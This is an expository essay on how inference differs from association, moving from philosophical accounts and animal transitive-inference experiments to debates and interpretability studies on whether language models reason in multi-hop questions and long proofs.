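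Associations can also form chains. If "salt" makes a person think of pepper, and pepper then makes her think of sneezing, she has reached sneezing through an intermediate idea without inferring anything about salt.

Argument has little effect on associations, as John Locke observed in the seventeenth century. Mandelbaum and Millière point out that even an offer of $50,000 to stop associating salt with pepper wouldn't break the link. The traditional way to break an association is through experience, such as repeatedly encountering one thing without the other. By contrast, someone who concluded from the rain that the streets are wet will normally change her mind on learning that the rain fell in another town.

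Because of such differences, Mandelbaum and Millière consider the phrase "associative inference" almost an oxymoron. They allow it one natural use, for cases where a person has drawn a conclusion from the same premises so often that the premises come to trigger it by habit. The thoughts still occur in the same order, but a different process produces them.

### Taking the premises as support

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, describes a person who wakes up and recalls that it rained. She knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so she concludes that they are wet, and this affects which shoes she puts on. Many psychologists divide thinking into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, effortful System 2. Her inference is conscious and voluntary but also quick and easy, so Boghossian calls it System 1.5. If he is right, speed can't distinguish inference from association.

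He instead proposes the Taking Condition. To infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. This excludes cases in which one belief merely causes another. Suppose remembering the rain makes a man gloomy, and his gloom makes him believe his football team will lose. He hasn't inferred that it will lose, because he never took the rain as evidence about football.

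It is hard to say what "taking" could be. The obvious candidate is another belief, namely that the premises support the conclusion. Lewis Carroll showed the trouble with this in 1895, in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Write P for "it rained last night" and Q for "the streets are wet". The thinker starts with two premises:

1. P
2. If P, then Q

If she also needs to believe that these premises support Q, she has a third belief:

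3. If 1 and 2 are true, then Q

But this belief looks like another premise. To use it, she would have to believe that 1, 2 and 3 together support Q, which adds a fourth belief, and so on without end. If she can move to Q at some point without adding a belief, she could presumably have done so at the start. Defenders of the condition reply that she would then have reached Q blindly, which the condition is meant to rule out.

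Wright (2012) responds by dropping the condition, and compares inference with rational action. Someone who takes an umbrella because it's raining acts for a reason, but it's not obvious that he must also judge that rain is a reason to take umbrellas. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, objects that the condition can't plausibly account for all the knowledge people gain by inference, and argues that we can understand inference without it. He doesn't claim that the condition is incoherent. Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, says that much of the debate among those three philosophers is about this condition.

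Everyday cases also raise doubts about the condition. In later work, Boghossian grants that the inference about the rain seems to involve no separate state of taking the premises to support the conclusion, although an adult could form that thought if asked. He also considers children's inferences, and a small child may have no concept of one thing supporting another.

Other philosophers keep something like taking but make it less demanding. Shea (2024), in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, argues that a feeling that the conclusion follows can play this role. A feeling isn't a further premise, so it doesn't obviously restart Carroll's regress. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, go further and treat rules built into the mind's architecture as the core of inference. For example, a mind might be built so that whenever it contains "P" and "if P, then Q", it adds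 "Q". The rule isn't one of the mind's beliefs, so the mind needs no further belief to apply it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that such a transition is enough for implicit taking, but that explicit taking requires something richer.

On their account, a thinker might make an inference without noticing it. Boghossian had set such cases aside because he wanted to explain conscious reasoning. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about which process should be called reasoning.

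### The argument from systematicity

A rule such as "from 'P' and 'if P, then Q', infer 'Q'" works for any P and Q because it depends on the form of the thoughts. In the same way, a thinker can infer "something bites" from "Rover bites", and the same step works with any other name or verb. Whether association could produce this sensitivity to form became a central question for connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units whose connections change with experience.

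Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that association couldn't explain reasoning. They observed that native speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity, and explained it by saying that the two sentences consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. A tourist with a phrase book lacks this ability, since he might learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's.

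They then made the same argument about thought. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so these thoughts must share parts too. They expected the same of animals. If an animal can learn to pick the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, they were prepared to bet that it can also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

Connectionist networks, as they described them, have no such parts to rearrange. Their output depends on connection strengths, which depend on what occurred together during training. A network could learn to go from "A and B" to "A" because its units for the two had often been active together. But its unit for "C and D" would have nothing in common with its unit for "A and B", so it would have to learn to go from "C and D" to "C" separately.

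Some critics doubt that human thought is as systematic as this. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, instead dispute the description of networks. They point to many attempts to build structured representations into connectionist models, and conclude that structure can't be the main point of disagreement. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already allowed that a network could implement a symbol-using system, much as electronic circuits do. They thought that in that case the symbols would explain the reasoning and the network would only be the hardware.

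More recent evidence favours the connectionists. Mandelbaum and Millière cite 2023 work by Lake and Baroni in which networks trained on many related tasks correctly interpreted new combinations of familiar elements, much as people do. So networks can learn to be systematic. This doesn't completely answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who also wanted to know why every human mind has this ability, since a network without the right training might lack it. But it undermines the argument that a system can't reason because it consists of weighted connections.

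### Two systems, or one?

Perhaps people both reason and associate. Sloman (1996), in *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning*, proposed that they have an associative system, which follows similarity and closeness in time, and a rule-based system, which works with symbols and variables. His evidence included cases where the two systems seem to give different answers at the same time. For example, a whale may still seem like a fish to someone who knows it's a mammal.

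Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, replied that Sloman had drawn the distinction too loosely and that sharpening it would require explicit models of each process. They also questioned his use of contradictory beliefs as evidence for two kinds of process. A person could arrive at such beliefs by applying two rules, one that classifies animals by shape and another that classifies them by how they feed their young.

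The demand for explicit models is fair, because a well-designed associative model can often reproduce behaviour that appears to follow a rule. The best-studied example comes from pigeons.

### Pigeons that choose B over D

If David is taller than John and John is taller than Peter, then David is taller than Peter. Psychologists call this step transitive inference. Jean Piaget thought that children couldn't do it consistently before about age seven, but in 1971 Bryant and Trabasso found that four-year-olds could, once they had memorised the comparisons. Their method, which used coloured rods, was easy to adapt for animals.

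In 1991, von Fersen, Wynne and colleagues trained pigeons to peck at one of two shapes (*Transitive Inference Formation in Pigeons*). The birds got food for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. Two of the six birds learned too slowly and left the study. After 125 sessions, the other four saw B and D together for the first time, and got no food whichever they chose. They chose B 87.5% of the time.

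The experiment needs five shapes because any pair that included A or E, the ends of the series, would be easy, since A always brought food and E never did. B and D had each been the right choice in one pair and the wrong choice in another, so the preference for B over D looks like an inference from B over C and C over D.

But von Fersen and colleagues explained it by reward alone. In their value-transfer theory, a shape gets a direct value from its own rewards and borrows some value from the better shape that appears beside it:

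V = R + a × V(better partner).

Here *R* is 2 for a shape that always brings food, 1 for a shape that is the right choice in half its pairs, and 0 for a shape that never brings any. The number *a*, between 0 and 0.5, sets how much value carries over. With a = 0.2, the values are:

| Shape | Direct value | Borrowed value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | none | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 1.4 |
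| C | 1 | 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28 | 1.28 |
| D | 1 | 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.256 | 1.256 |
| E | 0 | 0.2 × 1.256 = 0.251 | 0.251 |

B beats D because B's partner was A, which always paid. The choice of 0.2 doesn't matter, since the difference between B and D works out as

a × (1 + a) × (1 − 2a),

which is positive for every *a* between 0 and 0.5. A pigeon that simply pecks at the more valuable shape will choose B without representing any order, and without thinking of C.

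The theory correctly predicted a surprising result. D against E had been the easiest pair. After the researchers added a shape at each end of the series, so that E now brought food when paired with the new last shape, D against E became the hardest of the trained pairs, despite all the birds' practice with it.

If a bird inferred the answer stepwise, by recalling each trained pair between two shapes, it would make more mistakes on shapes further apart in the order because they would require more steps. Pigeons, monkeys and people all tend to do better on such pairs. This counts against a chain of remembered comparisons, but it fits both value transfer and a mental line on which distant items are easier to tell apart.

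Von Fersen and colleagues suggested that people solve these problems by value transfer too. That may be true when people learn by trial and error which button earns a reward. But value transfer can't explain how someone who hears once that David is taller than John and John is taller than Peter knows that David is taller than Peter, because none of the names was rewarded.

### How to reveal a represented order

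Pigeons can prefer B to D even when their training implies no order between the two. *Transitive inference in non-human animals* (Vasconcelos, 2008) describes an experiment in which pigeons were rewarded for choosing A over B and, on a separate branch, A over E, E over C and C over D. They preferred B to D. Value transfer predicts this, because B had appeared beside a shape that always earned a reward and D beside one that did so only some of the time.

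Value transfer can't fully explain why pigeons choose B over D, though. *Transitive inference in pigeons* (Weaver et al., 1997) controlled for it by rewarding choices of A only some of the time, so that B was paired with a stimulus no more rewarding than the one paired with D, and the pigeons still chose B.

Reward could still explain that result, because the pigeons' own mistakes affect how often each shape pays. A common model of learning from surprise changes a shape's value each time the bird chooses it. In simplified form, the new value is

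V + β × (1 − V) after food, and V − β × V after none,

where β is the speed of learning. A bird quickly learns to prefer A to B, so it seldom makes the mistake of choosing B. It takes longer to learn to prefer C to D, because C also goes unrewarded in one of its pairs. Its extra mistakes with D lower D's value, and B can end up ahead. According to Vasconcelos, models of this type reproduced the main pattern in von Fersen and colleagues' results when given the exact sequence of 27,000 trials.

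Von Fersen and colleagues closed the series into a loop by rewarding their birds for choosing the last shape over the first. The two birds that relearned the trained pairs then chose at chance on new ones. Value transfer predicts chance on new pairs, but it wrongly predicts that no bird could relearn the trained ones. An animal that represented the order would also choose at chance on new pairs, because a loop has no order to represent. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the birds relied on value transfer or represented the order.

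A better test makes reward and order predict different choices. In 2004, Lazareva and colleagues gave crows many extra trials with D and E where necessary, so that D had a better record of reward than B. Crows that chose by reward should then have preferred D. One group had also seen a circle after every choice, largest for A and smallest for E, which gave the shapes a visible ranking. That group still strongly preferred B, while a group that had seen the same circle each time showed no preference on average. In a similar experiment with pigeons, both groups preferred B. Reward models failed to predict these choices, although Vasconcelos still thought that such models explained the animal evidence better overall.

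An experiment with monkeys provides stronger evidence. In *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys*, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2019) made the rewards conflict with the order of a list, and the monkeys still learned to choose by the order. Jensen and colleagues conclude that expected reward alone didn't drive the choices, and that an abstract representation of the list explains them.

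Such a monkey may build the list during training and later read off which of two items comes first. It would then be using a represented relation, which value transfer doesn't require, but it wouldn't be working from one comparison to the next through C when it chose.

### Four criteria

The arguments and experiments suggest four criteria for telling an inference from an association. Suppose someone hears that David is taller than John and John is taller than Peter, and concludes that David is taller than Peter.

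| Criterion | How to check it | Is it disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| An intermediate state with the right content | Replace John with Ruth, who is taller than Sam. The conclusion should now be about Sam. | In part. Some inferences need no middle step. |
| A transition that depends on the relation | Replace "is taller than" with "likes". The conclusion should no longer follow. | Hardly, though philosophers disagree about whether form or content matters. |
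| The same procedure working on new content | Use names the person has never heard. | In part. It's unclear how general the procedure must be. |
| Taking the premises as support | Explain that these were two different Johns. The person should withdraw the conclusion. | Strongly. |

An intermediate state isn't enough to make a train of thought reasoning, since a person can drift by association from salt to pepper to sneezing. Reasoning may not always need an intermediate state in the obvious form either. Someone who pictures David, John and Peter standing in order of height can use the picture, instead of another thought about John, to tell whether David is taller than Peter.

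The most widely supported criterion is that a reasoning step must depend on the relation between the things it connects. If David likes John and John likes Peter, David may still dislike Peter. A thinker who moved from David to Peter only because John links them in memory would make the same move whether or not the relation carries over. Boghossian's condition and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's built-in rules both exclude such a move, in different ways. A further question is whether an inference must also rely on form. A person who goes straight from "it rained" to "the streets are wet", without thinking of the form "if P, then Q", seems to rely on what she knows about rain.

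Success on new content is weaker evidence of reasoning than it sounds, because value transfer, an associative process, would work on any five shapes a pigeon can tell apart. But the pigeon needs thousands of rewarded trials with each new set, whereas a person can draw the inference after hearing two sentences about strangers. New content is a more demanding test if the thinker has had no chance to build up separate associations with the new items. Requiring success on every subject would still be too strict, because people often reason well about familiar subjects and badly about unfamiliar ones.

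The case of the two Johns shows why the Taking Condition is hard to settle. Someone who withdraws the conclusion is responding to the loss of its support, and a bare association wouldn't produce that response. A defender of the condition could say that she took the premises as support all along. Wright or Smithies could agree that she made an inference but deny that it required any such state. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that following the rule was already a way of taking the premises as support, even if she never thought about support.

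## Does what language models do count as reasoning?

Most arguments about whether language models reason concern models that write pages of steps before they answer. Indirect questions raise the same issue on a smaller scale. If a model links Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin in a single forward pass, it may have made an inference, or one association may just have triggered another.

### The case that models only match patterns

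In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". They argued that a model learns only from the form of text, so it strings together pieces of language according to how they usually combine, without reference to their meaning. On this view, writing "Austin" after the sentence about Dallas involves no more reasoning than writing "pepper" after "salt and".

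In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested language models on problems such as multiplying long numbers. The models did well when they had probably seen the parts of a problem in training, and failed as the problems grew. Dziri and colleagues concluded that models match fragments of familiar computations instead of learning a general procedure.

Saying that a model stitches together familiar fragments doesn't settle whether it reasons. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a person would also need to have learned that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. If a model joins these facts because Texas links them, then stitching fragments together is the same as chaining facts. Stitching is an alternative to reasoning only if the model has learned the link between Dallas and Austin as well, because the two often appeared together in its training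 data.

A related argument is that small errors multiply. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, it gets *T* tokens right with probability *p*ᵀ. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) gives the example of a model that is 99.99% accurate on each token, which gets all 10,000 tokens right only 37% of the time. Lawsen objects that this argument assumes the model can't recognise its limits and adapt to them. The same arithmetic also applies to a careful clerk copying 10,000 figures, so it can show that a process is fragile without showing whether the process is reasoning.

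Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks that reasoning models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He calls it "approximate retrieval". In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), he compares the steps these models write to mumbling to jog one's memory. He thinks the steps fill the context with words that make a good answer easier to retrieve, and that it hardly matters what the words mean. In 2025 his lab replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Another study found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had minimal effect on their answers to math questions.

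These results are a good reason not to take written steps at face value. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that such steps can mislead readers. But if the reasoning doesn't happen in the written steps, something else produces the right answers, and the computation inside the network is an obvious candidate.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, compares three explanations of why models do better with written steps: the meaning of the text, the extra computation it allows, and the internal states that develop along the way. Extra computation explains why a row of dots can sometimes help as much as words, but not why changing a particular internal state changes the answer predictably. Wang therefore favours internal states as a working hypothesis, but accepts that written text matters more in tasks that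 force a model to depend on it.

### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

The most prominent evidence for the pattern-matching view comes from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles with adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of *N* disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

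Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that point the models began to write less, although they had plenty of room left. According to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, researchers at New York University saw a similar drop in effort when models had to follow formal grammar rules. The models Apple tested did no better when the prompt contained the algorithm for solving the puzzle.

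Lawsen replied that the test confused reasoning with the ability to write out a long list of moves, which models sometimes cut short on purpose. Some instances of a second puzzle, River Crossing, also had no solution. When he asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because the program is a textbook exercise that a model could have memorised.

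In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles and pointed out that the models make mistakes long before they reach their output limit. With eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first mistake came around move 40.

Occasional slips could explain much of the collapse. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would complete 73% of five-disk puzzles (31 moves) but only 8% of eight-disk puzzles. But it would also complete 90% of 11-move River Crossing puzzles, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed even though it almost always solved the five-disk puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models had seen few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training. This contrast is better evidence for pattern matching than the collapse is, but it isn't conclusive, because River Crossing requires the solver to look ahead, while each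 move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule.

The models in this test are also old. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the failures came from a quirk in how developers trained the models, and that models since GPT-5.5 don't have it. He agreed that repeating the experiment would be interesting.

### What the training objective leaves open

According to the parrot argument, a language model must contain only information about which words follow which, because training rewards it only for predicting the next word.

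The conclusion doesn't follow, because training scores a model's output and not the mechanism behind it. The experiment in *Grokked Transformers* is close to a direct counterexample. A single network, trained on the same data with the same objective throughout, first memorised its two-hop statements and later learned to chain facts. It already got nearly all of its training examples right when it changed methods, so nobody could have inferred which method it was using from its objective or its success in training.

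The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call a related mistake the redescription fallacy. Someone makes this mistake when they deny that a system has an ability because a less flattering description of the system is also true. A language model does multiply matrices and predict words, but this doesn't show that it can't reason. Few people conclude that humans can't reason because their brains pass electrical and chemical signals between cells.

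Neither point shows that language models reason. A model can meet the same training objective by chaining facts or by storing links, and the objective can affect which of these it learns. Zhang and Chen's models chained facts much less reliably when they were trained to predict every word instead of only the answer. Researchers therefore have to examine a model to find out what it learned.

Interpretability researchers tend to count a process as reasoning if it has an intermediate step that affects the answer. Lindsey and colleagues describe Haiku as using multi-step reasoning to get from Dallas to Austin because, when they replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California, it answered "Sacramento". But association can also run through an intermediate step. Someone whose thoughts drift from salt to pepper to sneezing would have ended up thinking of something else if salt had reminded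 her of the sea. A successful swap therefore shows that there is a chain, but it takes more evidence to show that the chain is reasoning.

The blogger Sean Goedecke defines reasoning more strictly. In a reply to a study of a toy model, he argues that reasoning means choosing between options and being able to notice a mistake, so a single mapping from input to output is only computation. This definition would exclude anything that happens in one forward pass, but it would also exclude Boghossian's example of the woman who remembers the rain and concludes at once that the streets are wet. If she is reasoning, then reasoning doesn't require weighing alternatives.

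### A matter of degree, or of words?

Kambhampati's "somewhere in the middle" implies that reasoning comes in degrees. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning.

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized researchers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then assumed that it understood. He suggested that they call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood.

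Suppose a language model answers indirect questions by chaining facts, such as finding the state a city is in and then using the state to find the capital. This process works better for countries than for years, and it usually fails after a few hops. Two people who accept all of this but disagree about whether the process is reasoning probably disagree only about what "reasoning" means.

Often, though, they disagree about what the model does. Someone who thinks the model retrieves familiar-looking answers will expect it to fail on an unfamiliar pair of facts, while someone who thinks it chains facts will expect it to succeed. The difference also matters in practice. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, says that to trust models, people need them to be right for the right reasons, and not only in fields where someone can check the answer.

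A single scale from association to reasoning may also be misleading. GPT-6 Astra can follow ten links when they are in the prompt but only about five from memory, so it has no single position on such a scale. The four criteria that distinguish inference from association describe its abilities in more detail.

### How models do on the four criteria

Models often have **an intermediate state with the right content**. Swapping the bridge entity produced the answer that matched the new entity in most trials with Claude models and Gemma. In a looped transformer, the later steps depended on the entity and not on how the model had reached it. Not every correct answer depends on such a state, because models also use stored links.

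The second step depends on the relation as well as the bridge entity, since the same internal representation of China could lead to a capital, a language or a continent, depending on the question in the prompt.

It is less clear whether models recognise when a relation doesn't carry over. If Texas is the state containing Dallas, then almost anything true of Texas is true of the state containing Dallas, so joining the two facts works nearly every time, but it fails for beliefs. Suppose Ann knows that Austin is the capital of Texas but thinks that Dallas is in Oklahoma. She doesn't believe that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, but a model that joined facts indiscriminately would answer that she does. Questions like this would be a harder test, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that some models would do badly on them, since the models they fine-tuned learned to infer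 a person's programming language from a country almost as readily as a spoken language from a city.

Whether the same procedure works on new content depends on where the facts are. A person who hears that David is taller than John and John is taller than Peter has both sentences in mind, and the closest equivalent for a model is to have both facts in the prompt. When the facts were in the prompt, the best models in *ImplicitHop* answered every two-hop question about things with invented names.

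Language models do worse when they have to recall the facts from memory. Llama 3 8B failed to join pairs of invented facts, and small models often need training examples that combine each second-hop fact with another fact before they can use it that way. So ordinary training teaches them something less general than a rule that applies to everything they know.

Someone who reasons takes her premises as support for her conclusion, so she withdraws it if she learns that her premises were about two different Johns. Within one forward pass, a model's answer can change in a similar way when researchers change the bridge entity, which links the two facts. But when researchers edit a fact by plain fine-tuning, the model often fails to connect the new fact to others. Better editing methods closed this gap, so the problem seems to be how fine-tuning stores a fact.

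Whether any of this counts as taking the facts as support depends on which philosopher's account you use. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, a rule-following transition built into a system is enough for implicit taking, so a model that reliably joins facts at the bridge entity could qualify. If taking requires a separate state that represents one thing as supporting another, the swap experiments provide no evidence that models do it, because they didn't test for such a state.

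The clearest two-hop cases count as reasoning on the more permissive view, though only as simple inferences over a limited range of facts. It is still an open question whether even "Austin" counts on the stricter view.

### Would recalling first and selecting afterward count?

According to Liu and colleagues' account, a model asked where the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" was born may have Tokyo among its candidate answers before it has identified John Lennon as the performer.

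The order by itself shouldn't matter. A detective who thinks of five suspects at once and then rules out four is reasoning, even though she thought of the culprit before ruling anyone out. But it does matter how she rules them out. A model that selects Tokyo because Lennon was married to Yoko Ono and she was born there is still using both links, only later than expected. It isn't using them if it selects Tokyo because the city has the highest total of separate associations.

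A change in the order of the relations could help to tell these apart. Prince William's wife's mother is Carole Middleton, but his mother's husband was Charles. Suppose that a model scored each candidate *a* by adding its associations with the words of the question:

score(a) = W(a, William) + W(a, mother) + W(a, spouse).

Both questions contain the same three terms, so every candidate gets the same score in both, and the model must give both questions the same answer. A model that answers both correctly has to represent which relation comes first. It might still have memorised the answers, so the test would need to use people whose relatives seldom appear in the same text.

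Real transformers are sensitive to word order, so this argument rules out only the crudest kind of selection. But it suggests that parallel recall counts as part of reasoning if the selection depends on how the relations fit together, not just on the sum of their strengths.

### What failures and right answers show

Failing on unfamiliar combinations doesn't prove that a model can't reason, because people fail too. In experiments by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, described on EurekAlert!, both people and models reasoned more accurately about situations that fitted their beliefs than about ones that contradicted them, although the logic was the same. People don't always generalise by rules either. According to the University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’*, models deal with unfamiliar words by analogy with stored examples, much as people do.

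Language models and people can fail in similar ways on some tasks but not on others. In March 2025, the Santa Fe Institute reported on a study by Martha Lewis and Mitchell that disputed claims of robust, humanlike reasoning in GPT-4, which was then two years old. On the study's letter-sequence puzzles, people still did well when the alphabet was in an unfamiliar order, but the GPT models did much worse.

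The failures of small models on two-hop questions look even stranger. To combine two facts, these models needed to have used the second one in an earlier inference. A person who knows that Otto plays the cello, and who works out that Otto is Mara's teacher, would hardly need such practice to conclude that Mara's teacher plays the cello. She might fail to bring the cello to mind, but it would be surprising if her failures followed this rule.

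A model's successes may come from reasoning even if its failures are very unlike a person's. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) discuss networks trained on sentences in which the word "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject. These networks often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that a network may learn to build structured representations, but only for the kinds of combination in its training data. If so, its failures show the limits of that ability, and researchers have to study its successes separately.

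The opposite inference, from a right answer to reasoning, is no safer. How much a right answer shows depends on how often a shortcut would have produced it. Suppose a model chains on half of all questions and is right 80% of the time when it does, while its shortcuts are right 60% of the time. The probability that it chained to a given right answer is then

0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 57%,

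hardly more than the 50% before anyone saw the answer. If researchers remove the easy questions, so that shortcuts succeed only 5% of the time, the same calculation gives 94%. A right answer to one of Greenblatt's questions about elements and ages is therefore much better evidence than a right answer about Dallas.

### One process at two levels?

"Statistical association" and "reasoning" may sometimes describe the same process. "Statistical association" describes how training produced the weights, or what a small part of the network does, while "reasoning" describes how larger states of the network relate to one another.

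The work by McCoy and colleagues, led from Yale, gives this idea some experimental support. They start from a difficulty with treating a network's state as a sum of associations. If the state for "cats chase dogs" were just the sum of the vectors for three words, it would be identical to the state for "dogs chase cats". Their hypothesis is that networks combine each word, or filler *f*, with a role *r* such as subject or object, and then add up the combinations:

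state = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b.

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and *W* and *b* reshape the result. "Cats" now contributes something different as a subject than as an object.

They fitted such formulas to GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it worked on arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. When they replaced the model's own states for the problem with the formulas' output, the model's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any of the six tasks.

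They also edited single parts. For a sentence in which economists stopped some polite tourists, they subtracted the part for "polite" describing the object and added the part for "polite" describing the subject. The model then usually behaved as if the economists had been polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, it responded as expected 90% of the time on average.

According to Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), McCoy compares this to a pointillist painting, which is a mass of dots up close and a picture from further away. In the paper, he and his colleagues think that neural networks approximate symbol systems without ever quite becoming them. Their position falls between two older views, one that the success of neural networks makes symbols unnecessary and the other that successful networks must be symbol systems underneath.

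A second network was trained to reconstruct a sentence from the model's state at the final full stop. It reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from the states in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% from the formula's versions of those states, which it had never trained on. The real states seem to contain the structure along with a good deal of noise.

These experiments test how a model represents the text in its prompt. McCoy and colleagues didn't try to explain how the network builds these representations, or test facts recalled from memory. Their work therefore answers the objection that networks can't reason because they have no structure to reason with, but it doesn't show how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin".

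A process can be described at two levels only if the higher-level description makes correct predictions of its own. Describing pigeons as inferring the order of shapes, rather than just associating them with food, fails this test. The pigeons preferred shape B to shape D even when their training implied no order between the two, a preference predicted by reward but not by inference. For the Dallas question, the higher-level description correctly predicts that replacing Texas with Georgia will lead to Atlanta.

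The same question arises about human reasoning. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) count people's ability to combine ideas and learn quickly among the strongest evidence that human minds work with symbols. That evidence becomes weaker if networks without built-in symbols can do the same. In its report on a language model that learned logical rules about as well as people do, The Debrief raises the possibility that people also approximate such rules by more associative means. If they do, finding association inside a model would be a poor reason to deny that it reasons.

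### What a long proof shows about a single step

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

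*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a proof that Claude can't have retrieved in finished form, because the problem had been open for more than 160 years. Claude had help from Alpöge, who describes guiding the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. If reasoning means reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow from one another, as Quanta Magazine defines it, then a system that writes out its steps can reason at great length.

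This doesn't mean that each step was itself reasoning. Suppose a model proposes a valid next step only 10% of the time, and a checker rejects all the others. A proof of 1,000 steps would take about 10,000 attempts, whereas without the checker the model would almost never get through ten steps in a row. Guessing would work less well in a real proof, because a valid step can still lead nowhere and the system also has to choose a direction. Not every such result depends on a checker, either. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about points in a plane, and Bubeck attributes this to the model's own chain of thought.

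But all these systems can write down an intermediate result and read it again, so they don't have to find it and use it in the same forward pass. A model that could make only one hop per forward pass could still, in principle, write a proof of any length.
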